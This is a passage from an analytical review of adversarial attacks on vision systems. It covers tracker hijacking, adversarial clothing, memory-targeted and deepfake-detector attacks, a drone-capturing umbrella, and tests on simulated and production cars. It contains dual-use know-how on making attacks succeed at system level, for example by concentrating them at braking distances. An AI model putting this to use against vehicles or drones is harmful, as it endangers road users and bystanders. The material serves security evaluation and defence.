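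With a lower threshold, the system would tolerate more misses. If one detection were enough, the system would miss a sign only if the detector failed in all 12 images, which has a probability of 10⁻¹² if misses are independent. But a single false detection would then trigger a warning. Pai did not include false detections in the calculation and left them for later work.

The result depends heavily on the misses being independent. The table below illustrates this with Pai's threshold and maximum miss rate, but it does not come from his paper. In every row, the detector misses 10 per cent of images overall, and the system fails if the detector misses seven or more of the 12.

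| How the misses fall | Chance that the system fails to confirm the sign |
|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.005% (5 × 10⁻⁵) |
| 1% of signs missed in all 12 images, other misses independent | 1% |
| Each sign missed in all 12 images or in none | 10% |

The independent case is well within the target, but the all-or-nothing case exceeds it by a factor of 500. A test on pooled images would give the same miss rate for both. Even if all other misses were independent, the target would allow no more than about one sign in 6,700 to be invisible in all 12 images.

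Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption does not hold, because neighbouring images are correlated. He defends using it to set requirements, such as a threshold and a maximum miss rate, but says engineers must then test the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences. He also argues that random errors lie between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a system that verifiably meets the requirements will meet the safety target however its errors are distributed.

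The defence works only if the engineer tests the whole rule. Pai's requirements include the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a system that passes a direct test of that target is acceptable however its misses cluster. But a system can meet the per-image requirement of 10 per cent and still fall far short of the target, as the last row of the table shows. The independence assumption is harmless as long as nobody treats the per-image result as proof that the system meets the target.

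However, showing directly with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ would require the system to confirm the sign in about 15,000 separate encounters without a failure. Testing individual images may not be easier. Pai used a deliberately pessimistic formula to calculate that checking the per-image miss rate would take about 26,400 independent images, and 12 pictures of the same sign from one approach do not count as 12 independent images.

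### When single frames make a system look worse

Confirmation is most useful against brief false alarms. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes a system that detects fire, smoke and weapons, reads number plates, and recognises faces and violent actions. They argue that tests on still images understate how well the system works, because most of its modules combine several frames before reporting anything.

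The fire and smoke module first discards detections with low confidence, an implausible size or the wrong colour. It then requires a detection to persist over several consecutive frames in roughly the same place. Dumitru and Spînu compared the full module with the detector alone on 49 video clips, 24 with fire or smoke and 25 without. The detector alone raised a false alarm in 13 of the 25 harmless clips, and the full module in only one. The detector alone found the fire or smoke in all 24 of the other clips, and the full module missed only one.

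The same module looked much worse on still images. Dumitru and Spînu tested its filters without the persistence rule on 4,306 photographs. The filters cut false alarms from 19.4 to 8.9 per cent, but they also cut detections from 89.7 to 53.6 per cent. A tester who saw only that result would think the filters were useless, because they discard about 40 per cent of the detector's correct alarms. In a video, the system has many more chances to detect a fire, so it can reject a real one in some frames and still catch it in others.

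The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the persistence rule. The photographs and videos came from different collections, and the full module in the video test combined the frame filters with the persistence rule. The filters alone had halved the false alarms in photographs. The video test included only 25 harmless clips, so the module's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent.

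The bare detector's result sounds worse than it is, because a clip counted as a false alarm if the detector reported fire or smoke in any frame. If errors were independent, a detector that was wrong in one frame in 400 would raise a false alarm in about half of all ten-second clips at 30 frames a second. A persistence rule is very effective against such errors.

Voting across frames cannot correct an error that recurs in almost every frame. A number-plate reader, for example, takes a vote among at least three readings of a plate and gives more weight to those with higher confidence. On 33 clips, this raised the number of plates read entirely correctly from 22 to 27. Most of the plates it still misread were wrong in almost every frame, for example because the software kept reading a 5 as an S, so the wrong reading won the vote.

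Confirmation also takes time. In a demonstration with one example of each event, the system reported a fire after 1.9 seconds and a weapon after 3.2 seconds. Two seconds hardly matter for a fire alarm, but a car at 30 miles an hour travels 43 metres in 3.2 seconds, which is more than the distance over which Wang and colleagues filmed their stop signs.

### When long runs of misses defeat the tracker

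A confirmation rule improves on single frames only while the detector is right often enough to pass the threshold. If an attack raises the miss rate in Pai's example from 10 to 90 per cent and misses are independent, the system fails to confirm the sign 99.95 per cent of the time, so the rule makes the attack more successful than its per-frame rate implies. Clustered misses would help the defender here. If the detector missed 90 per cent of signs in all 12 images and found the rest in all 12, the system would still confirm one sign in ten.

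*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a clothing pattern designed to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street and to produce long runs of misses. The researchers optimised it on photographs and on simulated people in motion, with a training term that rewards consecutive misses. At a simulated road junction, the YOLO v2 detector's longest run of misses was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. An earlier pattern, AdvReal, mostly made the detections flicker.

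Under the 60-frame requirement, even 29 misses would not remove a pedestrian the tracker had already accepted. Yet two of the four trackers Huang and colleagues tested often failed. The table gives each tracker's failure rate and the longest time it lost the person.

| Tracker | Failure rate, ordinary clothes | Failure rate, AdvReal | Failure rate, AdvSerial | Longest loss, ordinary clothes | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
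|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 28.6% | 56.7% | 10 frames | 74 frames |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 61.5% | 89.5% | 8 frames | 47 frames |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 36.9% | 29.2% | 13 frames | 13 frames |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 frames | 8 frames |

DeepSORT and ByteTrack both depend on steady detections. ByteTrack can also use low-scoring boxes, which should help when a pattern only lowers the detector's confidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that AdvSerial pushed many scores below even ByteTrack's lower limit.

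The trackers' longest losses were much longer than the detector's longest run of misses at the simulated junction. The required hit count may be one reason, because one or two detections between long gaps are not enough to bring back a person the tracker has dropped. The person also wears the pattern from the start, so the attack can work by preventing the tracker from accepting a track instead of removing an existing one. Differences in detectors or footage may also contribute.

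QDTrack was more resistant. It compares the learned appearance of objects across frames, and Huang and colleagues say this use of earlier frames made up for some of the missed detections. AdvSerial doubled QDTrack's failure rate but did not lengthen its longest loss. The flickering AdvReal pattern harmed QDTrack more than AdvSerial did. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected because it has no separate detector to attack. It searches each new frame for a stored picture of its target.

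The patterns also disrupted tracking in different ways. AdvReal caused an average of 22.4 breaks in DeepSORT's tracks, against 5.3 for AdvSerial, but its longest loss was only 39 frames. Frequent breaks may be the worse fault in a system that counts pedestrians, since it can count one person several times, while one long loss is more serious in a system that raises an alarm when someone enters a restricted area.

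Tests with printed clothes suggest that the runs would be less steady on a real street. Huang and colleagues found that YOLOv5 detected a person wearing the pattern in 8.7 per cent of frames when the person stood still and 35.6 per cent when they walked, because moving limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose more of the body's outline. If detections were independent, the chance of six in a row in any given six frames of walking would still be only 0.2 per cent. A tracker with H = 6 would accept the person more easily if detections clustered as the arms swung.

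Huang and colleagues also tested Sparse4D-v3, a driving detector that uses temporal fusion, on a public set of driving scenes. It failed in 36.0 per cent of cases without any pattern, 36.2 per cent with AdvReal and 65.8 per cent with AdvSerial. They conclude that temporal fusion filters out patterns whose effect varies from frame to frame, but not one that works steadily. However, AdvTshirt, an older pattern trained without the term for long runs of misses, reached 64.6 per cent. This near-tie makes it doubtful that such runs explain AdvSerial's success against temporal fusion. A ranking based on single images would not have predicted the near-tie, since AdvTshirt scored 50.5 per cent against YOLO v2 and AdvSerial scored 89.7 per cent.

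## Attacks that work through what the system remembers

The clothing pattern AdvSerial defeated some trackers by making the detector miss a person for long stretches. An attacker can do similar damage with far fewer bad frames by changing what the system carries over from one frame to the next, such as an object's estimated velocity or the network's internal memory. The per-frame success rate can be very low because most of the damage happens after the detector has returned to normal.

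### Tracker hijacking

Tracker hijacking, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrupts the velocity estimate that a tracker uses to bridge gaps in detection. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the car's box with a similar one slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position enough to match, so the tracker records a sideways movement that never happened. By the time the detector returns to normal, the track may have drifted too far for the real box to match it.

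An attack on the tracker in the earlier example, which has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and a minimum overlap of 0.3, takes only three bad frames. Suppose the tracker is following a car whose box is 40 pixels square and stays at 600 pixels because the car is travelling at the same speed as the one carrying the camera.

| Frame | Detector reports the car at | Tracker predicts | Overlap | Position afterwards | Velocity afterwards |
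|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 (false) | 600 | 0.33 | 610 | 4 |
| 2 | Nothing | 614 | – | 614 | 4 |
| 3 | Nothing | 618 | – | 618 | 4 |
| 4 | 600 (correct) | 622 | 0.29 | 622 | 4 |

In frame 4 the detector finds the car in the right place, but the overlap is just under 0.3, so the tracker rejects the match. The old track keeps moving sideways at 4 pixels per frame. With a reserved age of 60 frames, it ends up 250 pixels from the car, more than six times the car's width. The real car counts as a new object and needs six detections before the tracker accepts it. If the patch had only hidden the car in the same three frames, the track would have stayed at 600 and matched the car again in frame 4.

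Three bad frames in a 90-frame video give the attack a per-frame success rate of 3.3 per cent. A tester who checks only whether the detector reported a car would count two of them, because the detector did report a car in frame 1, but in the wrong place.

Jia and colleagues tested hijacking digitally, on the same 20 clips they used for plain hiding. They had picked these from a random sample of 100 because the clips suited the attack. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, which might cause an emergency stop. In the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the road, so that the car behind might hit it.

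The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, regardless of the hit count and reserved age. One frame was enough in 30 or 50 per cent of cases, depending on the tracker's noise setting. With three frames, hijacking succeeded nearly every time, while plain hiding succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time. Making a parked car appear to move into the road took fewer frames than making a car appear to move out of it. A parked car already drifts towards the edge of the picture as the camera approaches, so a false velocity towards the centre separates the track from the car sooner.

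The test stopped at the tracker and did not include a planner or brakes. The two versions of the attack would probably not be equally dangerous. A false car in the road can stay on the list for two seconds. A real car ahead is missing for only about 0.2 seconds after the attack, and in the example above the drifting track has moved only about a car's width by then. An absence that short would matter mainly to a car following very closely.

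These results also complicate the choice of reserved age, because a high value protects against plain hiding but makes a hijacked track last longer. With a reserved age of five frames, the false car would disappear after a sixth of a second.

### Hijacking with a real patch

Jia and colleagues left physical tests to later work. Their attack is harder to carry out physically than hiding an object, because the patch must make the detector produce a box of a particular shape in a particular place, while a hiding patch only has to lower the detector's confidence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a patch to do this in *ControlLoc* and tried it on a real car.

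They first tested it on recorded video from two driving datasets, using combinations of four detectors and four trackers. The attack succeeded in 98.1 per cent of cases on average, about four times as often as the 2019 method in the same tests. The older method had scored nearly 100 per cent in its original paper. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to the design of its patches, which had to erase one box and create another at the same time. The original score also seems to apply only once a patch has fooled the detector in three frames in a row, which leaves out the hardest part of the attack.

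For the physical test, the team attached patches to the rear of a car and varied the background, the light, the direction of the false movement and the goal of the attack. The attack succeeded in 77.5 per cent of tests on average, and the system tracked the car normally whenever there was no patch. The team then tested the attacks in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving software, where they caused collisions or unnecessary emergency stops at an average rate of 81.3 per cent.

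The physical tests show that a real patch can hijack a track, but the evidence for crashes comes from simulation. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but did not need to know the tracker. Ma and colleagues justify this by noting that trackers of this kind generally have similar designs.

### Memory inside the network

A tester can read the position and velocity in a Kalman filter and notice when they are wrong. A detector with temporal fusion carries large arrays of numbers from one frame to the next. These numbers have no obvious meaning, so the tester has to infer their influence from the detector's output.

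In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with BEVFormer, a network that combines images from six cameras into a map of the car's surroundings and carries that map over from frame to frame. They digitally added a traffic cone to recorded scenes, 6.5 metres in front of the car, and altered its colours so that the network would miss it. The cone stayed at the same spot on the road throughout a sequence of about 20 frames. They scored the cone by the network's highest confidence for any cone detected within a metre of its true position, and counted the attack as successful if the score fell below 0.3.

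In the most informative comparison, the current image always showed the altered cone. The researchers varied only the earlier images, which showed either the ordinary cone or the altered one. The first row of the table gives the score without any attack.

| Cone in the current image | Cone in earlier images | Average score | Cones hidden, out of 181 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.793 | 0 |
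| Altered | Ordinary | 0.239 | 129 (71.3%) |
| Altered | Altered | 0.103 | 155 (85.6%) |

The last two rows use the same current images, so a test that gives the network only the current image must produce the same result for both. The 26 additional hidden cones are entirely due to the earlier frames. When those frames show an ordinary cone, the network's memory evidently retains enough evidence of it to keep some cones detectable. A tester who altered only the last frame of a sequence would therefore underestimate how often a real object could go undetected, because a real object looks the same in every frame.

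Most of the effect still came from the current image, which lowered the score by 0.55, while the earlier images lowered it by a further 0.14. Cui and colleagues did not include an ordinary cone that follows altered ones, which would have shown whether altered earlier images can hide an object that the current image shows clearly.

The earlier frames can also change which attack looks stronger. The team compared the cone in the table with a second version, designed without accounting for how changes to earlier frames would affect the memory. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. When the earlier frames showed an ordinary cone, the second version was slightly stronger, scoring 0.229 against 0.239. When they showed the altered cone, it was weaker, scoring 0.125 against 0.103. These differences are small, only three hidden cones in each direction, but a tester who altered only the current frame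 would have picked the version that is weaker when the earlier frames are altered too.

How the tester constructs the history matters more. Another detector in the study, BEVFusion, combines the current camera images with the current lidar sweep and nine earlier ones. When the researchers simulated each sweep from the position where the car had recorded it, the attack hid 82.3 per cent of the cones. When they copied the current sweep into the earlier ones, the figure fell to 58.6 per cent. Putting the cone only in the current sweep gave 77.9 per cent, but the ordinary cone's average score also fell without a history, from 0.443 to 0.327, so some of the apparent successes were probably cones that the detector would have missed anyway.

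All these cones existed only in software, and the researchers had full access to the networks. Distance also limited the attack, which needed a score below 0.30 to succeed. A version of the cone optimised for several viewing angles scored 0.07 at 6.5 metres but 0.60 at 10 metres. An approaching car would probably detect the cone and then lose it, so the outcome would depend on whether a later stage kept the cone on its list.

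### One bad frame in a learned tracker

Some newer trackers replace the Kalman filter and the matching step with a network. For each object, the network keeps a set of numbers called a query, which represents the object's appearance and motion. It computes each frame's query partly from the previous one, so an error in one frame can affect all later ones.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks, together called FADE, on five trackers of this type, using videos of pedestrians. One fills the tracker's limited number of queries with false objects, displacing real ones. The other makes an object's new query so different from its previous one that the tracker no longer links the two. Both attacks use full access to the tracker to compute faint digital noise, which they add to a single frame.

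In one example, the researchers attacked frame 10 of a video. By frame 11, the tracker MeMOTR had dropped every pedestrian, and it did not start to follow any again until frame 25, although every frame after the tenth was clean. At 30 frames a second, the tracker followed no pedestrians for about half a second because of one bad frame. A single-image detector run on the first 25 frames could fail on at most one of them because of the attack, so the attack's per-frame success rate would be at most 4 per cent.

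One example does not show how often a tracker fails for that long. For whole videos, the team reported HOTA, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects with how consistently it follows them. For each tracker, the table compares the stronger of the two FADE attacks with tracker hijacking and Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes.

| Tracker | No attack | Tracker hijacking | Daedalus | FADE |
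|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 55.9 | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 45.5 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 37.3 |

Hijacking was usually the weakest attack, as expected, because these trackers have no Kalman filter whose velocity it could corrupt. The benefit of attacking the memory is less clear. Bouzidi and colleagues say that FADE defeats trackers that can filter out simple flooding, but Daedalus did about as well on three of the five trackers. FADE had a large advantage only on Samba. In more crowded videos, it also had a large advantage on MeMOTR, whose score fell from 69.6 to 37.7 with FADE and to 62.5 with Daedalus.

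The researchers found better evidence that the memory matters when they removed the part of the second attack that makes an object's new query differ from its old one. Samba's score rose from 48.0 to 61.6, almost its normal level, and the scores of MeMOTR and CO-MOT rose by 10 to 12 points.

The team also simulated two attacks on a camera, one using sound to shake its stabiliser and the other using electromagnetic interference. These attacks lasted three frames and lowered the scores by about 6 to 16 points in the less crowded videos. The simulations used effects that earlier researchers had measured on real cameras, but the team did not attack a working camera connected to a tracker.

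### When memory dilutes an error and when it prolongs it

The same memory can protect against one attack and worsen another. For example, suppose a network scores an object by averaging the evidence from the last eight frames, with 0.9 for a normal frame and 0.1 for an attacked one. Each attacked frame among those eight lowers the score by 0.1.

If the detection threshold is 0.45, the network still finds the object after four attacked frames in a row, whereas a single-frame detector would miss it in all four. If the threshold is 0.75, two attacked frames lower the score to 0.7, and it stays there until the first attacked frame drops out of the average. The network then misses the object in seven frames, six of which are clean, while a single-frame detector would miss it in only the two attacked frames.

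This memory will at least recover, because it keeps nothing for longer than eight frames. The velocity in a Kalman filter and the queries in a learned tracker have no such limit, because each new value depends on the previous one.

Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025), in *SEE NO EVIL*, studied how memory length affects referring trackers, which follow only the objects that match a written description. They compared TransRMOT, which carries over information from the previous frame alone, with TempRMOT, which keeps a memory of eight frames. They attacked one to five consecutive frames of a street video in which the trackers had to follow people wearing trousers. The table gives the HOTA scores.

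| Attacked frames | TransRMOT | TempRMOT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 89.3 |
| 1 | 50.6 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 34.5 | 39.9 |
| 4 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| 5 | 36.7 | 35.3 |

Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that a memory is highly effective against brief attacks but loses its value when bad frames fill it. Their table supports the second claim better than the first. TempRMOT started 16 points ahead of TransRMOT and had lost that lead after five attacked frames. But it lost 30 points after just one attacked frame, while TransRMOT lost 22. The benefit of memory is clearer in how well the trackers kept people's identities. Directly after one attacked frame, the identity switch rate was 7.9 per cent for TempRMOT and 47.2 per cent for TransRMOT.

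The researchers also varied the length of TempRMOT's memory while attacking two frames. Its score rose unevenly from 43.1 with a two-frame memory to 58.0 with an eight-frame memory. This suggests that a longer memory helps a tracker recover, because more clean frames remain to outweigh the attacked ones.

The result is tentative because it comes from one video and one description. It is also inconsistent with the previous test, which used the same video and description. After two attacked frames, TempRMOT with its normal eight-frame memory scored 58.0 here but 45.5 in the table above. That difference is almost as large as the benefit of the longer memory.

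A longer memory would not necessarily help against FADE either. If an attack makes a tracker drop an object, older frames help only if the tracker can still link them to the object when it detects the object again.

### Deepfake detectors that use sequences

Deepfake detectors classify videos of faces as real or manipulated. Some examine each frame separately, while sequence-based detectors also use inconsistencies between frames. Sequence-based detectors might seem harder to fool, because noise that disguises each frame could itself create inconsistencies between frames.

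Shahriyar and Wright (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness of Sequence-based Deepfake Detector Models by Adversarial Perturbation*, tested this on two detectors from 2018 and 2019. Both extract features from each frame and pass them to a network with memory. The researchers added faint noise to every frame of manipulated videos and measured the share of frames the detectors then labelled as real.

With full access to the detectors, the stronger of Shahriyar and Wright's two attacks succeeded in 99.7 and 98.8 per cent of frames. An earlier study they summarise had reached 99.9 and 98.2 per cent on two frame-based detectors. The memory therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access.

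The attack may have been slightly easier to see than the one in the earlier study. The largest change to any pixel averaged 5.5 to 6.1 per cent of the full brightness range, compared with 4.0 to 4.7 per cent before. Shahriyar and Wright attribute the increase to the need to fool both the part that examines the image and the part with memory. But the two studies used different attack methods, which could also account for the difference.

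Attacks were less successful when the attacker had no access to the target detector. When the researchers computed the noise on one sequence-based detector and used it against the other, the stronger attack succeeded in 63.8 and 67.1 per cent of frames. The earlier study had reported 97.0 and 86.7 per cent on frame-based detectors. Its attacker, however, could query the target repeatedly and adjust the noise, so the lower figures are weak evidence that sequence-based detectors are safer.

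Although these detectors have memory, the test was still largely frame-by-frame. Shahriyar and Wright did not optimise the noise jointly across frames, and their success rate does not take the order of the results into account. An online platform needs one verdict for the whole video, and the number of misclassified frames needed to change that verdict depends on how the platform combines the frame results. The researchers also left out video compression, which most uploaded videos undergo and which may weaken faint noise. Their detectors correctly classified only 81 to 85 per cent of the unaltered test material, so better-trained detectors might be harder to fool.

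### Checking whether the motion makes sense

If an attack creates false motion, a defender can check whether the motion is plausible. Some defences examine the sequence of boxes to check whether an object moves and changes size as expected for its label, whereas AdvIT works on the pixels of each frame. For example, a parked car should not jump sideways, and a pedestrian should not move as fast as a lorry.

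Such a check should catch the hijacking in the earlier example. The false box appears half a car's width to one side of the real one. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, it seems to have moved 90 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which is about 60 miles an hour sideways. An attacker could evade the check by moving the box more slowly. But at a more believable two metres a second, the attack would have to succeed for about 15 frames in a row, instead of three, before the tracker lost the car.

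The defender cannot make the check too strict, because ordinary detectors also misplace boxes from one frame to the next. If the system rejected every sudden movement, it would discard correct detections and might react late to a car that really swerved.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to get past consistency checks. It targets a drone that follows a person at a constant distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size in the picture. The person opens an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flies closer until someone can catch it with a net or it crashes.

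The team reports that existing consistency checks can detect earlier attacks on trackers but did not detect its own. The umbrella makes the box change consistently over time, much as it would if the person were really walking away. The box's motion then fits the label "person", so the boxes and labels alone give a check no basis for rejecting it.

The attack also has to keep working as the drone's movement changes the picture. The person looks larger as the drone approaches, so the pattern has to keep the tracker's box too small at ever shorter distances. In flight tests by Xie and colleagues, the umbrella always brought a drone they had built themselves, with a tracker they knew fully, close enough to be captured, crashed or attacked in other ways. It also affected three commercial drones whose software they couldn't access.

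A frame-by-frame test could easily miss this failure, because the attack can work without making the tracker lose the person. A tester who counts the frames in which the tracker still follows the person might record no failures. Measuring the size of the box in each frame would reveal the error, but only if the tester knew the person's true size in the picture. The drone would need similar information to defend itself, for example from a separate sensor that measures the distance to the person.

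## What happened when laboratory attacks met whole driving systems

Xie and colleagues flew a real drone at their umbrella, but most researchers who attacked road signs tested only the detector. Two studies by overlapping teams tested these attacks on whole driving systems. In 2023, Wang and colleagues drove a simulated car towards altered stop signs, and it stopped every time. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same kinds of attack on four production cars, and nearly all the attacks failed. The 2023 study attributes the failures to the tracker, while the 2024 study suggests that a long-lasting memory for signs may be a major factor. The data support the first explanation better than the second.

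### No violations in the 2023 simulation

The simulation covered three attacks that hide stop signs: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks that Wang and colleagues call SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They tested five combinations of one attack and one detector, using four detectors in all. For each combination, the simulated car approached the sign ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, from varying starting positions, and never crossed the stop line.

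The table compares this result with each detector's average miss rate for the sign across the nine distance ranges. The paper reports these averages for the altered sign. The averages for the unaltered sign are calculated from the paper's detection rates for each range.

| Detector | Attack | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
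| YOLO v3 | SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 | FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The sticker attack on YOLO v2 had the highest component-level success rate, 71.2 per cent, but raised the detector's miss rate by only about five points. YOLO v2 found no signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not, and those distances make up five of the nine ranges. The other attacks raised miss rates by 5 to 15 points. The success rate counts signs the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the attacker, which explains part of the gap between component and system results.

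The rest of the gap arose because most of the misses occurred further away, before the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 miles an hour, the car had to start braking about 15 metres from the stop line. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4 per cent of frames, so the tracker had the sign on its list before the car reached the braking point.

Wang and colleagues limit the zero to cases in which the car behaved well with an unaltered sign, so in their later tests they leave out YOLO v2 above 25 miles an hour and YOLO v3 at 35. At 35 miles an hour, the braking distance is about 20 metres, so a car that cannot detect any sign beyond 20 metres will have trouble stopping with or without a sticker.

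The result also depends on how hard the car brakes. A braking distance of 15 metres at 30 miles an hour implies a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, which the paper treats as the maximum. The researchers repeated the test of FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 miles an hour, trying three sets of tracker settings at both that deceleration and a gentler 3.4. The attack now caused violations in 18 per cent of runs on average, and all the violations occurred with the gentler braking. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, and at that distance YOLO v5 never found the altered sign. But it found the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames, so the car might have missed some of these stops without any attack.

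The random deletion of detections described earlier is another weakness, because it treats frames as independent even though the study was designed to go beyond per-frame success rates. If a detector misses 10 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, it could be missing every frame on one real drive in ten and none on the rest, but independent draws will almost never hide the sign throughout that stretch. More simulated runs would not reveal this problem, because every run uses the same measured rates.

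### The same attacks aimed at the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter for braking. Earlier methods had optimised their patterns on pictures in which the sign appeared equally often at every size. But the sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign grows slowly at first and quickly at the end. The number of frames at a given size is therefore proportional to 1/s², where s is the width in pixels. For example, the sign is 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is 60 pixels wide. The redesigned attacks use this distribution and ignore distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector seldom finds even an unaltered sign.

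The table gives the results for the redesigned attacks, with the original miss rates in brackets. The original attacks caused no violations at any of these speeds. A dash marks a speed the researchers excluded because the car did not reliably stop for an unaltered sign.

| Detector and attack | Missed at all distances | Missed in the critical range | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
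|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, stickers | 87.8% (71.2%) | 84.6% (33.1%) | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 70.4% (53.3%) | 65.6% (33.8%) | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 62.3% (41.0%) | 57.4% (26.6%) | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The per-frame success rate predicts these outcomes poorly. The original stickers had a rate of 71.2 per cent against YOLO v2 and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE had a rate of 70.4 per cent against YOLO v3 and caused a violation in every run at 30 miles an hour. The miss rate in the critical range differs much more between the two cases, at 33.1 per cent for the original stickers and 65.6 per cent for the redesigned FTE.

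Speed matters because a slower car can wait longer before braking. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned attack hid the sign in about 98 per cent of frames between 20 and 35 metres, which was enough to prevent a car travelling at 35 miles an hour from stopping in time. Between 10 and 15 metres it hid the sign in only 4 per cent of frames, so a car travelling at 25 miles an hour still had time to detect the sign and stop. The 10 per cent in the table came from a variant with a smoother pattern that worked better at close range.

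The simulation also shows that an older attack can succeed without redesign. When the pedestrian wore a published T-shirt pattern meant to hide people from detectors, the car hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs on average, compared with 82 per cent for a redesigned pattern. The collision rate for the original pattern ranged from zero with YOLO v3 at 25 miles an hour to 100 per cent with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35. The paper gives no collision rates for ordinary clothes, so weak detectors may again account for part of the effect. Even so, the finding of "no system-level effect" applies to particular stop-sign attacks on a particular simulated car.

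### Thirty combinations on four cars

The 2023 study did not show how a commercial system would behave. To find out, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and drove them past printed signs on the roof of a car park. They call the cars C1 to C4 and do not say which model is which. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

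The researchers generated patterns with the same three attacks, using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as stand-ins for the cars' unknown detectors. Three attacks, two stand-in detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles an hour, the speed limit on the roof, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the car did not display the sign before passing it. The cars display a speed limit only after passing the sign, so an attack on a speed limit sign counted as successful if the limit did not appear after the car passed.

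Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 failed on all three drives and two succeeded on all three. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign recognition. One used the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used SIB, designed on YOLO v5. Both attacks failed when the stand-in detectors were swapped. FTE failed on all four cars, although its original paper had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

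The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average per-frame success rate of 51.6 per cent for patterns transferred from one detector to another. In the car test, an attack succeeded only if the sign stayed off the display for a whole approach, so it could fool a car's detector in half of all frames and still score zero.

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues tested whether the cars retained a sign after it was hidden. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds, while C1 did not retain it in any test. Retaining a sign until the car has passed it is called spatial memorization. Trackers in the research literature typically keep an undetected object for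 three seconds at most.

### How memory separates hiding from appearing

This kind of memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing, which estimate system-level success from the rates researchers already measure on detectors.

Suppose a car memorises a sign once it has detected it for t seconds. At a speed of v metres per second, it travels vt metres in that time. If the detector can find the unaltered sign from d metres away, the approach contains

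m = d / (vt)

stretches of that length. The car can memorise the sign in any of them, so a hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches, while an appearing attack needs only one.

Researchers usually measure success in a number of distance ranges instead. Let there be n ranges of equal length, and let f_i be the per-frame success rate in range i. Each range then contains m/n = d/(nvt) stretches. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability f_i, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding throughout range i is f_i multiplied by itself d/(nvt) times. The chance of hiding the sign over the whole approach is the product over all ranges:

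SysHA = ∏ f_i^(d/(nvt)).

For an appearing attack, f_i is the rate at which the detector reports the false sign. The attack fails in a stretch with probability 1 − f_i and fails altogether only if it fails in every stretch, so

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt)).

For example, a hiding attack might have f = 0.9 at every distance, with a detection distance of 30 metres and a memorising time of one second. At 35 miles an hour (15.6 metres per second), the approach contains 1.9 stretches and SysHA is 0.9^1.9, or 82 per cent. At 5 miles an hour, it contains 13.4 stretches and SysHA falls to 24 per cent. By this formula, the slow drives on the car park roof were a much harder test for hiding attacks than an ordinary road would be.

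Wang and colleagues applied SysHA to the three hiding attacks, each against the detector it was designed for. They had measured the per-frame rates outdoors, using printed signs at distances of up to 30 metres.

| Hiding attack | Detector | Average per-frame success | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers of Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

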